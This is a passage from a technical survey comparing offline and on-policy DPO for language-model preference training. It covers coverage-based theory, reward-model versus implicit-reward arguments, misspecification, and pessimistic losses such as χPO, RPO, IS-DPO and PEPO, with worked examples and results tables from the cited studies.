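The offline figure is a worst-case lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs sampled from the reference policy, whatever its loss function. The on-policy figure is enough for ordinary DPO with fresh samples, without special exploration.

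With $R = 7$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = e^7$ (about 1,100), offline training needs about 110,000 pairs. On-policy training needs about 4,900, the larger of its two terms; the other is about 4,700. These figures leave out constants and some logarithmic factors.

The saving comes from a feedback loop. If the sampler is at distance $r_k$ from the target and each round uses $n$ pairs, the distance after the next round is roughly

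$$r_{k+1} = R\,\sqrt{\frac{C(r_k)}{n}}.$$

A better policy has a smaller $C(r_k)$, which makes its next batch more informative, which makes the next policy better again. With $C(r) = e^r$ and 4,900 pairs per round, the formula gives:

| Rounds completed | Distance from target | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 1,097 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

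The figure of 4,900 pairs omits a logarithmic factor for the number of rounds, so four rounds use 19,600 pairs in total. This is still less than a fifth of the offline requirement.

The loop starts only if the batches are large enough. With 1,000 pairs per round, the formula gives a distance of 7.3 after the first round, which is no better than the starting distance. Poor coverage therefore still hinders on-policy sampling at first. If good answers are extremely rare under the reference policy, both methods need many samples before they learn anything about them. For the offline learner, however, poor coverage also increases the number of samples needed for every later gain in precision, since halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples $C/\varepsilon^2$.

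The calculation also suggests how to divide a labelling budget between batches. The batch needed to shrink the distance by a given factor is proportional to $C(r)/r^2$. With $C(r) = e^r$, this ratio is 22 at a distance of 7, 1.8 at a distance of 2, and 110 at a distance of 0.1. Early batches should therefore be large because coverage is poor, and so should the last batch because the remaining error is small. The batches in between can be much smaller.

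### What the theorem leaves out

The formal version of the recursion contains a constant factor of about 2,800, before accounting for the number of features, so the worked example shows how the requirements scale but doesn't give a realistic number of labels to buy.

The analysis also restricts the policy to fixed features, whereas a neural network learns new ones during training. Fixed features make the DPO loss convex, so the analysis can assume that each round finds the exact minimum. The target must also vary in every feature, so it cannot always give the same answer.

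Another assumption is *realisability*, which means that some allowed value of $\theta$ represents the target exactly. This excludes preferences that the model can't express. The bound on $\theta$ also excludes the failure in the three-response example, because every policy in the class can produce the same responses as the reference policy, and the probability ratio never exceeds $e^{2R}$. In this theory, offline DPO learns slowly but eventually learns the target. The theorem can therefore explain why offline DPO needs more data, but not why its quality would rise and then fall.

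Finally, the theorem requires an exact judge, one whose labels follow the true Bradley–Terry preferences. Kim and colleagues note that with any other judge, the policy would converge to the judge's preferences instead. Good coverage would then speed up convergence to the wrong target. The theorem therefore explains how fresh samples reduce extrapolation error, but it doesn't cover errors in the judge.

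### Five rounds against five epochs

Kim and colleagues also tested DPO on real models. Pythia-1.4B wrote two summaries of each Reddit post, and a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters chose between them. The on-policy run repeated this for five rounds, while the offline run trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. The same reward model labelled the data for both runs, unlike in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

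GPT-5-mini compared the summaries with the starting model's, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. The on-policy win rate rose quickly in the early rounds. Offline DPO soon levelled off and got worse after the first epoch, even though the starting policy had written all of its pairs. Data that cover the starting policy well are evidently not enough once training has changed the policy.

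For general chat, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with the reward model ArmoRM as the judge. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.97 | 31.37 |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.26 | 41.18 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83 | 37.64 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16 | 40.99 |
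| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44 | 43.54 |

After three rounds, on-policy DPO led by 4.2 points with the length correction and by 2.4 points without it. Its gains shrank from 7.9 points in the first round to 3.3 in the second and 2.3 in the third, which fits the theory, but most learning curves flatten this way. Offline DPO scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions (57.2 against 55.5), and on ARC, a set of school science questions (65.6 against 64.5). The results table gives no error margins. It also reports offline DPO only after its third epoch, so it doesn't show whether the offline policy had already peaked.

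Both experiments report quality by round, so they do not show whether on-policy training gave higher quality for the same drift. The on-policy runs also had five times as many labelled pairs for summaries and three times as many for chat. Some of their advantage may therefore come from the extra labels and not from having the judge label the policy's own responses.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

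Swamy and colleagues base their doubts about fresh samples on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. A reward model's labels therefore add no information beyond the human choices it learned from. In principle, one could compute the best policy for a given reward model without drawing any samples.

Their equivalence proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, and it holds whatever the coverage of the data. It is compatible with Song and colleagues' separation theorem because that assumption fails in Song and colleagues' setting. There, the learned reward has a bound that does not apply to DPO's implicit reward.

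In theory, equal models should give equal results. Swamy and colleagues suggest that results differ in practice because judging is easier to learn than writing, which is known as a *generation–verification gap*. They give the example of a maze, where checking that a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall is easier than producing one, which requires knowing the right direction at every junction.

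A language model faces a similar problem at every token. For a reward $r$, with $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy, the best policy must score each possible next token $a$ after the text $s$ as

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ continuing } s,\,a} \exp\big(r(y)\big).$$

If a good summary mentions a product's price exactly once, a judge can check this by counting the mentions. Writing the summary is harder, because the writer has to know at each word whether the price has already appeared and how likely it is to appear later. DPO lets a policy serve as a reward model, but the network still has to learn these token-by-token values.

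A separate reward model can learn a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and online training then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies with the same limited data.

Several measurements support this account. Swamy and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. The reward model was better at predicting held-out choices and at picking the best of many new summaries. They also trained a policy as a classifier without a reference policy, and its results fell between those of the other two. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries nearly as well as one of equal size, and a larger one was not clearly better. This suggests the rule for judging summaries is fairly simple.

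A revised version of the paper gives the win rates against human-written summaries:

| Data for DPO training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Human comparisons, one epoch | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Human comparisons, two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| Samples from the fine-tuned model, labelled by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Samples from the offline DPO policy, labelled by the reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

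The samples from the fine-tuned model came in one batch before preference training began. With the same number of updates, they still raised the win rate by about 6 points over the human comparisons at both model sizes. Refreshing the sampler cannot explain this gain. A consistent judge or the choice of the best and worst of 25 summaries may explain it. Coverage may also have contributed, since a range of other models had written the summaries in the human dataset. At 2.8 billion parameters, sampling from the already improved policy brought no further benefit.

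Swamy and colleagues also argue that a faulty KL penalty is not the main problem with offline DPO. Their online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation and still gave different results. SimPO, a related method with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. These are good reasons to doubt that regularisation is the whole explanation, but they do not address Kim and colleagues' argument about informative samples.

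The information-theoretic argument also has a gap, because it ignores the amount of computation required. Computing the best policy directly from a reward model would mean summing over every possible text, and sampling makes the problem manageable. Swamy and colleagues tested whether this explains the benefit of fresh samples by adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset. This nearly tripled the amount of online data, but the win rate barely changed. Because the extra samples were for different prompts, the test shows that more data of the same kind made little difference. It does not show that the policy could have done without samples of its own responses.

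### Models that cannot represent the right answer

Realisability is a strong assumption, and when it fails, either method can do better. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, study *misspecified* model classes, in which no setting of the parameters gives the right answer. They first assume unlimited data and exact optimisation to isolate the effect of misspecification.

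| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF may not |
| No | No, and both models can represent the same rewards | RLHF equals offline DPO; online DPO can beat both |
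| No | No, and one model can represent more rewards than the other | Either method can win |

When only the policy is too limited, fresh samples may not be enough. DPO trains the policy to match preference probabilities, but if it can't match them all, the policy that fits the labels best may not have the highest reward. Shi and colleagues give a case in which online DPO remains worse than RLHF even with exact labels and a sampler designed to make its gradient resemble RLHF's.

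Fresh samples can help when both models are limited, as a small calculation shows. Suppose answers are short, medium or long, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The model can learn only one number, $w$, which is the reward for each step up in length. It therefore has to treat length as always good or always bad. The reference policy rarely gives long answers, so the offline pairs mostly compare short with medium, and the best fit is $w = 0.35$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the resulting policies are:

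| Policy | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Offline DPO, exact fit | 0.4% | 12% | 87.5% |
| Online DPO, small updates | 28% | 51% | 21% |

Offline DPO correctly learns that medium answers beat short ones, but it extrapolates that long answers are better still and gives them most of the time. The average reward falls from 0.45 to 0.12. In online DPO, long answers start losing comparisons to medium ones as soon as they become common, and training settles at $w = 0.06$. Online DPO then gives medium answers 51% of the time, which is almost the highest share this model can reach.

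If training in this example fitted each batch exactly before refreshing the sampler, the second batch would consist almost entirely of long answers and a few medium ones. The new fit would make $w$ strongly negative, and the policy would give almost nothing but short answers. Under Kim and colleagues' assumptions, an exact fit in every round is safe because one value of $\theta$ fits all batches. When no single value fits them all, frequent refreshes also keep the policy from overreacting to its latest batch.

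Limited data can have a similar effect to a limited model. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, where the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model trained to favour simple explanations can exploit this, and its squared error after $n$ comparisons is at most of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. DPO has to fit token values that mix the reward with the expected quality of what follows, which hides the simple structure, and its error is at least of order $d/n$. With $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 5$ and constants dropped, the bounds after 1,000 comparisons are 0.19 for the reward model and 1 for DPO. The two bounds are equal at about 29,000 comparisons, so the reward model's proven advantage is confined to small datasets.

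This result supports Swamy and colleagues' explanation in a precise but deliberately simple case. Using 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons about safety and helpfulness, Shi and colleagues also found that a separate reward model beat DPO's implicit reward as the dataset shrank.

They tested the effect of weak models with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and used a fixed harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer and output. RLHF with the true reward did better than online DPO when the policy was weak. Online DPO did better than RLHF when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was also weak. However, online DPO always receives labels that follow the true reward in their framework, so its advantage over RLHF with a weak reward model comes partly from more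 accurate labels. GPT-2 Large is also very small by current standards.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

Evidence from mathematics favours the coverage account over one based purely on the ease of learning a judge. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, an exact checker labelled both the offline and the online answers, so there was no need for a judge learned from preferences. Online DPO still beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500. The data-processing argument does not apply here, because the checker supplies new information with each answer. The shuffled-data test also supports the coverage account, since changing only the order of the same labelled pairs hurt the policy.

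In Swamy and colleagues' test with two-word summaries, online training hardly helped. The coverage account predicts the same result, which makes the test less decisive. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. A better test would remove some common two-word summaries from the offline data. If online training then helped, coverage would be the more likely cause.

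In the test with hidden reference summaries, online training scored 0.352 and offline DPO scored 0.354. A second offline epoch reached 0.358, so the policy still had room to improve. But the coverage account does not predict that fresh samples help when their labels are uninformative, so this result is also compatible with both explanations.

A simple third run added to Kim and colleagues' summarisation experiment would help more. In each round, the policy could train on new pairs sampled from the starting model and labelled by the same reward model. This run would have as many different pairs as the on-policy run, but none from the policy being trained. If it did as well as the on-policy run, the benefit would come from having more of the reward model's labels, and if it levelled off like the offline run, from sampling the current policy.

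Larger datasets would also help test these theories. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to vanish with unlimited human comparisons, because the data would then determine the right policy directly. Kim and colleagues' theory also implies that the gap would close, but slowly where coverage is poor. If the models are misspecified, the gap may remain however much data comes from the reference policy, as in the example with answer lengths. Swamy and colleagues found about the same gap with smaller fractions of the summarisation dataset, which suggests that even the full dataset is far too small to distinguish these predictions.

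Comparing model sizes could help to identify misspecification, since a larger policy can represent more. Tang and colleagues found a smaller gap at 11 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence because that model had a shorter training run. A clean test would compare policies of different sizes at the same KL divergence, using the same judge and number of labelled pairs.

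## What a better loss can do without new samples

Offline DPO may degrade because its data contain too little information, or because it uses that information poorly. In the second case, a better loss might be enough without new samples. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for the second explanation and propose *pessimism*, a principle from offline reinforcement learning. A pessimistic learner values each response at the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, so it avoids responses that the data hardly cover, even when its best estimate of their reward is high.

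If pessimism works, it takes far fewer resources than online training, because it needs no judge and no new responses during training. IPO's finite margin already made degradation milder, but it gave no guarantee about responses outside the data. The newer methods are designed to provide such a guarantee.

### Competing with the policies that the data cover

These guarantees use an average form of coverage. If $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the data, the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

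$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient equals 1 when $\pi = \mu$ and grows as the policy favours responses that are rare in the data. Suppose $\mu$ gives a decent answer half the time and a brilliant one once in 200 samples. A policy that always gives the decent answer has a coefficient of 2, while one that always gives the brilliant answer has a coefficient of 200.

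With a *single-policy* guarantee, the number of pairs needed to do nearly as well as a target policy depends only on that target's coefficient, $C$. With an *all-policy* guarantee, $C$ is the largest coefficient of any policy the model can represent, even if the target is well covered. The number of pairs scales as $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in reward. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, matching the policy that gives the decent answer takes about 200 pairs with a single-policy guarantee and 20,000 with an all-policy one. DPO has only an all-policy guarantee, which is why it needs something like Song and colleagues' global coverage.

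The reference policy has a coefficient of 1 on data it wrote itself. A single-policy guarantee therefore implies that, with enough pairs, training won't make the model much worse than it was at the start. The guarantee doesn't give the same assurance that the model will find the brilliant answer.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one term of the DPO loss. Write $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log z$, and χPO replaces it with $\beta(z + \log z)$:

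$$L_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(z_w + \log z_w) - \beta(z_l + \log z_l)\big)\big].$$

The full method also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range.

A logarithm grows slowly, so under DPO a response's probability has to grow enormously to match a high reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy for DPO's objective can multiply a response's probability by up to 22,000, compared with at most 11 for χPO.

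The added $z$ corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(z-1)^2]$, which is the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ shifted and scaled by constants. Huang and colleagues choose this penalty because the coverage coefficient limits how wrong a learned reward can be on a new policy's responses. If the reward has a root-mean-square error of $e$ on the reference policy's responses, its average error on another policy's responses is at most of order $e\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. KL divergence can be small even when this bound is large. For example, a policy that gives 10% probability to a response that is one-in-a-million under the reference policy has a KL divergence of only about 1.1, but a coverage coefficient of about 10,000.

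χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula for the implicit reward breaks down. Any positive weight on the logarithm is enough for the theory.

In the earlier riddle, DPO and IPO give the same loss whether the probabilities of sponge, pipe and the unseen response, tornado, are 50%, 25% and 25% or 2%, 1% and 97%, because the log-ratio gap between sponge and pipe is the same. Under χPO the gap shrinks from 1.44 to 0.72, so if labellers always prefer sponge, the loss rises when probability moves to tornado. This protection fails if labellers split evenly between sponge and pipe, because the χPO loss is then smallest whenever those two are equally likely, whatever tornado's probability. The theorem covers such cases by assuming that implicit rewards stay within a bounded range for every response, including unseen ones.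 This assumption limits how far the probability of a very rare response can rise.

Huang and colleagues also construct a problem with four responses in which the reference policy gives a decent answer half the time. Two rare answers, A and B, each have a probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs, and a poor answer makes up the rest. The model can represent only two scoring rules, which differ in whether A or B is the excellent answer. In truth it is A. With 100 pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. Both rules then fit equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one. For $\beta = 0.1$, the formulas give these policies:

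| Response | True reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Rare A | 1 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare B | 0 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Poor | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Average true reward | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Both methods learned the same wrong rule, but only DPO ended up worse than the reference policy. DPO also made the decent answer less likely, although that answer won its comparisons with the poor one. A higher $\beta$ helps DPO here. Its best average reward is about 0.42, at a $\beta$ of roughly 0.2, while χPO's best is 0.48. But Huang and colleagues find that as the dataset grows, DPO approaches the decent answer's reward exponentially more slowly than χPO does, even with the best $\beta$.

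Their main theorem bounds χPO's shortfall against any target policy $\pi^*$ by terms of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}} \;+\; \beta\, C(\pi^*) \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta n}.$$

The second term is the error from constraining the policy, and the third is the error from over-optimisation. The best $\beta$ balances the two, but it depends on the target policy's coefficient, which nobody knows in advance. Choosing $\beta$ without the coefficient weakens the guarantee from $\sqrt{C/n}$ to $C/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy, and its constants grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

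In the experiments, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on the Reddit summaries with three random seeds. GPT-4o compared the final checkpoints with a baseline:

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

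The large difference at the lower $\beta$ shows that the loss can determine whether an offline run fails. At DPO's usual setting, one epoch with $\beta = 0.05$, DPO and χPO did equally well within the margin of error. χPO also lost 8 points by the fourth epoch. In this experiment, χPO made bad settings far less harmful but didn't clearly raise the best achievable win rate.

Comparing χPO with DPO at equal values of $\beta$ also slightly favours χPO. Near the reference policy, $z + \log z$ changes twice as fast as $\log z$, so χPO starts out like DPO with double the $\beta$. This accounts for some of χPO's lower KL divergence, but a factor of two can't explain a gap of 51 points.

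### A supervised loss as a hidden adversary

Many engineers add a supervised loss to DPO to keep the preferred responses likely. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that this common fix can be a form of pessimism. They imagine an adversary who picks the reward function $r$ after the learner has picked a policy:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + L_{\text{data}}(r) \Big\}.$$

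Here $L_{\text{data}}$ measures how badly the reward function fits the recorded choices, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If the data contain little information about a response, the adversary can lower its reward while barely worsening the fit, so the learner gains nothing by favouring it.

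Under certain conditions the maximum and minimum can trade places. The best policy for a fixed reward then has the exact solution behind DPO, and substituting it leaves

$$L_{\text{RPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}[-\log \pi(y \mid x)].$$

The loss no longer contains the adversary, and its new term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline and call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

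In the riddle, the supervised term is 0.7 when the sponge's probability is 50% and 3.9 when it is 2%, so it opposes any shift of probability to the tornado. Changing $\beta$ can't do this, because on any given pair it changes only the size of DPO's gradient, while the supervised term also changes its direction. The supervised term works like the best-of-2 loss, whose performance fell little when Tang and colleagues shuffled the data.

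Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee in which the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pairs. The weight $\eta\beta$ in their theorem shrinks as $1/N$, so the pull towards the preferred responses weakens as $N$ grows. But exchanging the maximum and minimum requires a convexity condition, which holds, for example, if the average of any two allowed reward functions is also allowed. Huang and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic for language models and prove that RPO has no single-policy guarantee without it.

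Their four-response problem shows why. The DPO policy gives the decent answer a 40% probability under either scoring rule, so the supervised loss can't distinguish the right rule from the wrong one. A more flexible model could raise the decent answer's probability directly.

Results for RPO are mixed. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and report that RPO did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. RPO also slowed the fall in the probability of preferred responses. But when Nguyen and colleagues tested it on Reddit summaries at $\beta = 0.01$, its win rate still peaked early and then declined.

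### Reweighting the old pairs

Nguyen and colleagues' own method tries to imitate online DPO with stored data. Each pair receives an importance weight,

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

which multiplies its DPO loss. Pairs that the current policy would often write count for more, and pairs that it has abandoned count for less. If the reference policy wrote the data and can produce every response that the current policy can, the weighted loss equals the online DPO loss on average. It also restores the link between the loss and the KL penalty that ordinary offline DPO loses as the policy drifts.

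For example, if training has cut the probability of each response in a pair to a tenth of what it was, the importance weight is 0.01 and the pair has almost no influence. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average probability ratio fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs had any effect. At low $\beta$ the policy stopped near a KL divergence of 30, much as it would with early stopping, although the method uses no validation set.

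Reweighting resembles online training only while the dataset contains what the policy writes. Once a policy has moved to tornado answers that no pair includes, reweighting can only reduce the influence of the old pairs. This stops further drift but can't correct a bad response that has already become common.

As in off-policy reinforcement learning, a few extreme weights could dominate an update, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, evidently a misprint for the smaller.) The best cap, about 2.7, gave a win rate of roughly 92% on the summaries and the highest KL divergence of the caps they tried.

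On the summaries at $\beta = 0.01$, χPO and the reweighted loss IS-DPO both avoided the decline seen with the other methods, and IS-DPO drifted much less. At $\beta = 0.1$, IS-DPO drifted further than the others and won more often. These results are better evidence than Huang and colleagues' experiment that a new loss can improve the best result as well as prevent a collapse.

The results on dialogue and general instructions were closer. The first column gives win rates against the preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue data, as judged by GPT-4. For the two benchmarks, the models were trained on UltraFeedback.

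| Loss | Dialogue | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

All these runs used one epoch and $\beta = 0.05$, which gives DPO little time to degrade. Under those conditions, two of the three modified losses did worse than plain DPO on dialogue. Holding a policy back does some harm, and it brings little benefit when over-optimisation isn't serious. The weights were also only approximate, because other models had written the answers.

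### Pessimism without knowing who wrote the data

χPO and IS-DPO both treat the reference policy as the author of the data. A response with a low reference probability then counts as poorly covered. Since other models wrote UltraFeedback's answers, the reference probability is a bad guide to how often a response appears there. Proprietary developers don't usually release the probabilities that would correct it.

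Barla and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three possible responses, the second of which was the best. The data distribution gave the responses probabilities of 4%, 93% and 3%. When the reference policy matched this distribution, χPO beat DPO. The researchers then used a reference policy that gave the third response 99.95% and each of the others 0.025%. χPO failed because it treated the high reward of the best response as unreliable, even though that response made up 93% of the data. DPO also failed, because it overestimated the rare responses.

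Their alternative, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), estimates uncertainty from disagreement between policies. It splits the dataset into $L$ separate parts and trains one policy on each, using a slightly more cautious version of DPO's loss. To answer a prompt, it gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. The policies should agree where data are plentiful but can disagree where data are missing. No step requires the probability of a response under the distribution that generated it.

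Suppose two policies answer the riddle as follows. This leaves out a correction that puts the policies on a common scale.

| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | 50% | 45% | 45% | 64% |
| Pipe | 20% | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| Tornado | 28% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Cloud | 2% | 32% | 2% | 3% |

Each policy has drifted to a different unseen answer, so taking the minimum removes most of both errors. If both had drifted to the tornado, PEPO would have kept that error. The policies in a real ensemble start from the same model and differ only in small sets of added parameters, so they may well share some errors.

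Rejection sampling avoids having to sum the minimum over all possible texts, which is infeasible. PEPO draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies gives that answer, divided by the probability the sampled policy gives it. In the example, it accepts 70% of answers. The acceptance rate can be very low for long texts, so Barla and colleagues also apply the minimum one token at a time. The exact method had the best win rate, while the token-level version generated answers faster, though still more slowly than DPO. Training takes about as much compute as one DPO run because each policy sees only its own part of the data.

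The guarantee is single-policy and needs no knowledge of the data distribution, but it covers only problems with finitely many prompts and responses, where data on one response teaches the policy nothing about another. The required number of pairs grows with the square of the number of possible responses. There are $10^{235}$ possible texts of 50 tokens, so the bound has no practical meaning. For a single prompt and 95% confidence, the theorem would also require an ensemble of about 3,800 policies. In the experiments, two or three worked best, and larger ensembles did worse because each policy had less data.

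PEPO's practical results are stronger than this theory would suggest. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rate against the starting model rose and then levelled off, while DPO's fell. With Llama 3.1 8B, PEPO reached 76.1% at its best epoch, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with the supervised loss, each also at its best epoch. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, in the same order. The standard errors are about 1.5 points. Some of the gain may come from combining several policies, which can help for reasons unrelated to pessimism.

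The methods differ in what they assume about the data:

| Method | What it needs to know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| χPO | the reference policy wrote the data | single-policy, for general model classes |
| RPO | samples from a baseline that the data cover | single-policy, under a convexity condition |
| IS-DPO | the reference policy wrote the data | equals the online loss on average |
| PEPO | nothing about the source | single-policy, for finite tables of responses |

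Computing RPO's loss requires the preferred responses but not their probabilities, although Barla and colleagues count RPO among the methods that need to know the data distribution. The preferred responses make up half the dataset, so no response can be more than twice as common among them as in the whole dataset, and the data automatically covers them as a baseline. RPO is weaker on the convexity condition.

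PEPO also outputs a procedure that combines several policies, so there is no single checkpoint to train in another round. It is therefore easier to use as a final step than in the repeated rounds of an iterative method.

### Varying the sampler and the loss together

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when each kind of change matters. They varied how fresh the samples were and whether the loss actively lowers the probability of some responses, which they call a negative gradient. DPO, IPO and reinforcement learning have a negative gradient, unlike supervised training on the preferred or highest-scoring responses.

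Their simplest task had responses of ten tokens, a vocabulary of 100 and an exactly known reward, which rules out judge error. They tested two reward functions, one where the best responses were rare under the reference policy and one where they were common. Fresher samples sped up learning in both cases, but stale ones did much less harm when the best responses were common. Offline IPO beat offline supervised methods, again by less in the second case. A supervised loss nearly matched IPO once it included a term that lowered the probability of bad responses. That term also moved the policy further from where it started, as measured by KL divergence.

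In the next experiments, researchers trained language models to write answers of a certain length. They used a learned reward model to guide the training, but could measure the true reward exactly.

| Task | Good answers under the reference policy | Fresher samples | Pushing down rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible answer | rare | helped | helped |
| Shortest answer, with data skewed towards short ones | rare | helped more | helped |
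| Answer of average length | common | little effect | little effect |

The third task is the clearest case in which on-policy sampling added little. The policy was already near its goal, so it never had to move beyond what the original data covered. In the other two tasks, on-policy DPO learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO, on-policy reinforcement learning or on-policy supervised training. Fresh samples and a contrastive loss therefore worked better together than either did alone.

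At full scale, Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions with a gold reward model. Fresher samples raised the gold reward for both supervised and reinforcement learning methods. In separate offline tests on AlpacaFarm, and on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B, DPO improved far more than supervised training on preferred responses.

In the offline DPO run with Pythia, both preferred and rejected responses became less likely, while in the run with Mistral the preferred ones became more likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to UltraFeedback's pairs, which often pair a strong model's answer with a weaker model's, and to Mistral's greater capacity. The first explanation agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of similar responses cause the worst displacement.

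Most of these experiments plot reward against training steps, and the oldest samples in the main length experiments were only about four updates old. Slower learning may therefore explain much of the difference, as it did for PPO in Noukhovitch and colleagues' runs. Reusing samples could even help, since a supervised method did better with two updates on each batch than with one. The study gives better evidence on when fresh samples speed up learning than on whether they improve quality at a given drift.

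Tajwar and colleagues also did not vary pessimism. Their contrastive losses help a policy move away from the reference policy quickly, whereas a pessimistic loss limits how far it can move where data are scarce. Their results suggest that pessimism should hurt performance little when good answers are common under the reference policy, and more when they are rare.

### Staying near the data or extending it

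The four-response problem illustrates the trade-off. Offline, χPO mostly gives the decent answer and earns an average reward of 0.47, while DPO favours the riskier answer B and earns 0.20. If both policies then sample new pairs for a competent judge, 48% of DPO's pairs compare answer B with a different response, and the judge's labels soon reveal the mistake. Since the model can represent only two rules, it switches to the correct one and gives answer A 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.80. With the correct rule and the same $\beta$ of 0.1, χPO still gives answer A only 3% of the time and earns 0.50.

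The example makes sampling look more effective than it would be in practice. A real model that learned B was bad would still have to sample A to learn that A was good. If the judge also overrated B, online DPO would keep its bad policy, while χPO would still limit B to 3%. Pessimism limits the damage from a wrong reward whatever caused the error, while sampling can correct the reward if the judge is right.

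No loss can supply comparisons that the data lack. Huang and colleagues prove this for preferences that may be circular. They construct two problems with different solutions that can't be distinguished using the offline data, even though those data cover a best policy for each problem well. Any offline method therefore makes a substantial error on at least one of the problems, however many comparisons it has.

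The case for changing the loss is strongest for runs with many epochs or a low $\beta$, where switching from DPO to χPO changed the win rate by tens of points. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between offline and online DPO, but it compares a robust method with badly tuned DPO. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, online training reached a higher peak than offline runs pooled from many settings.

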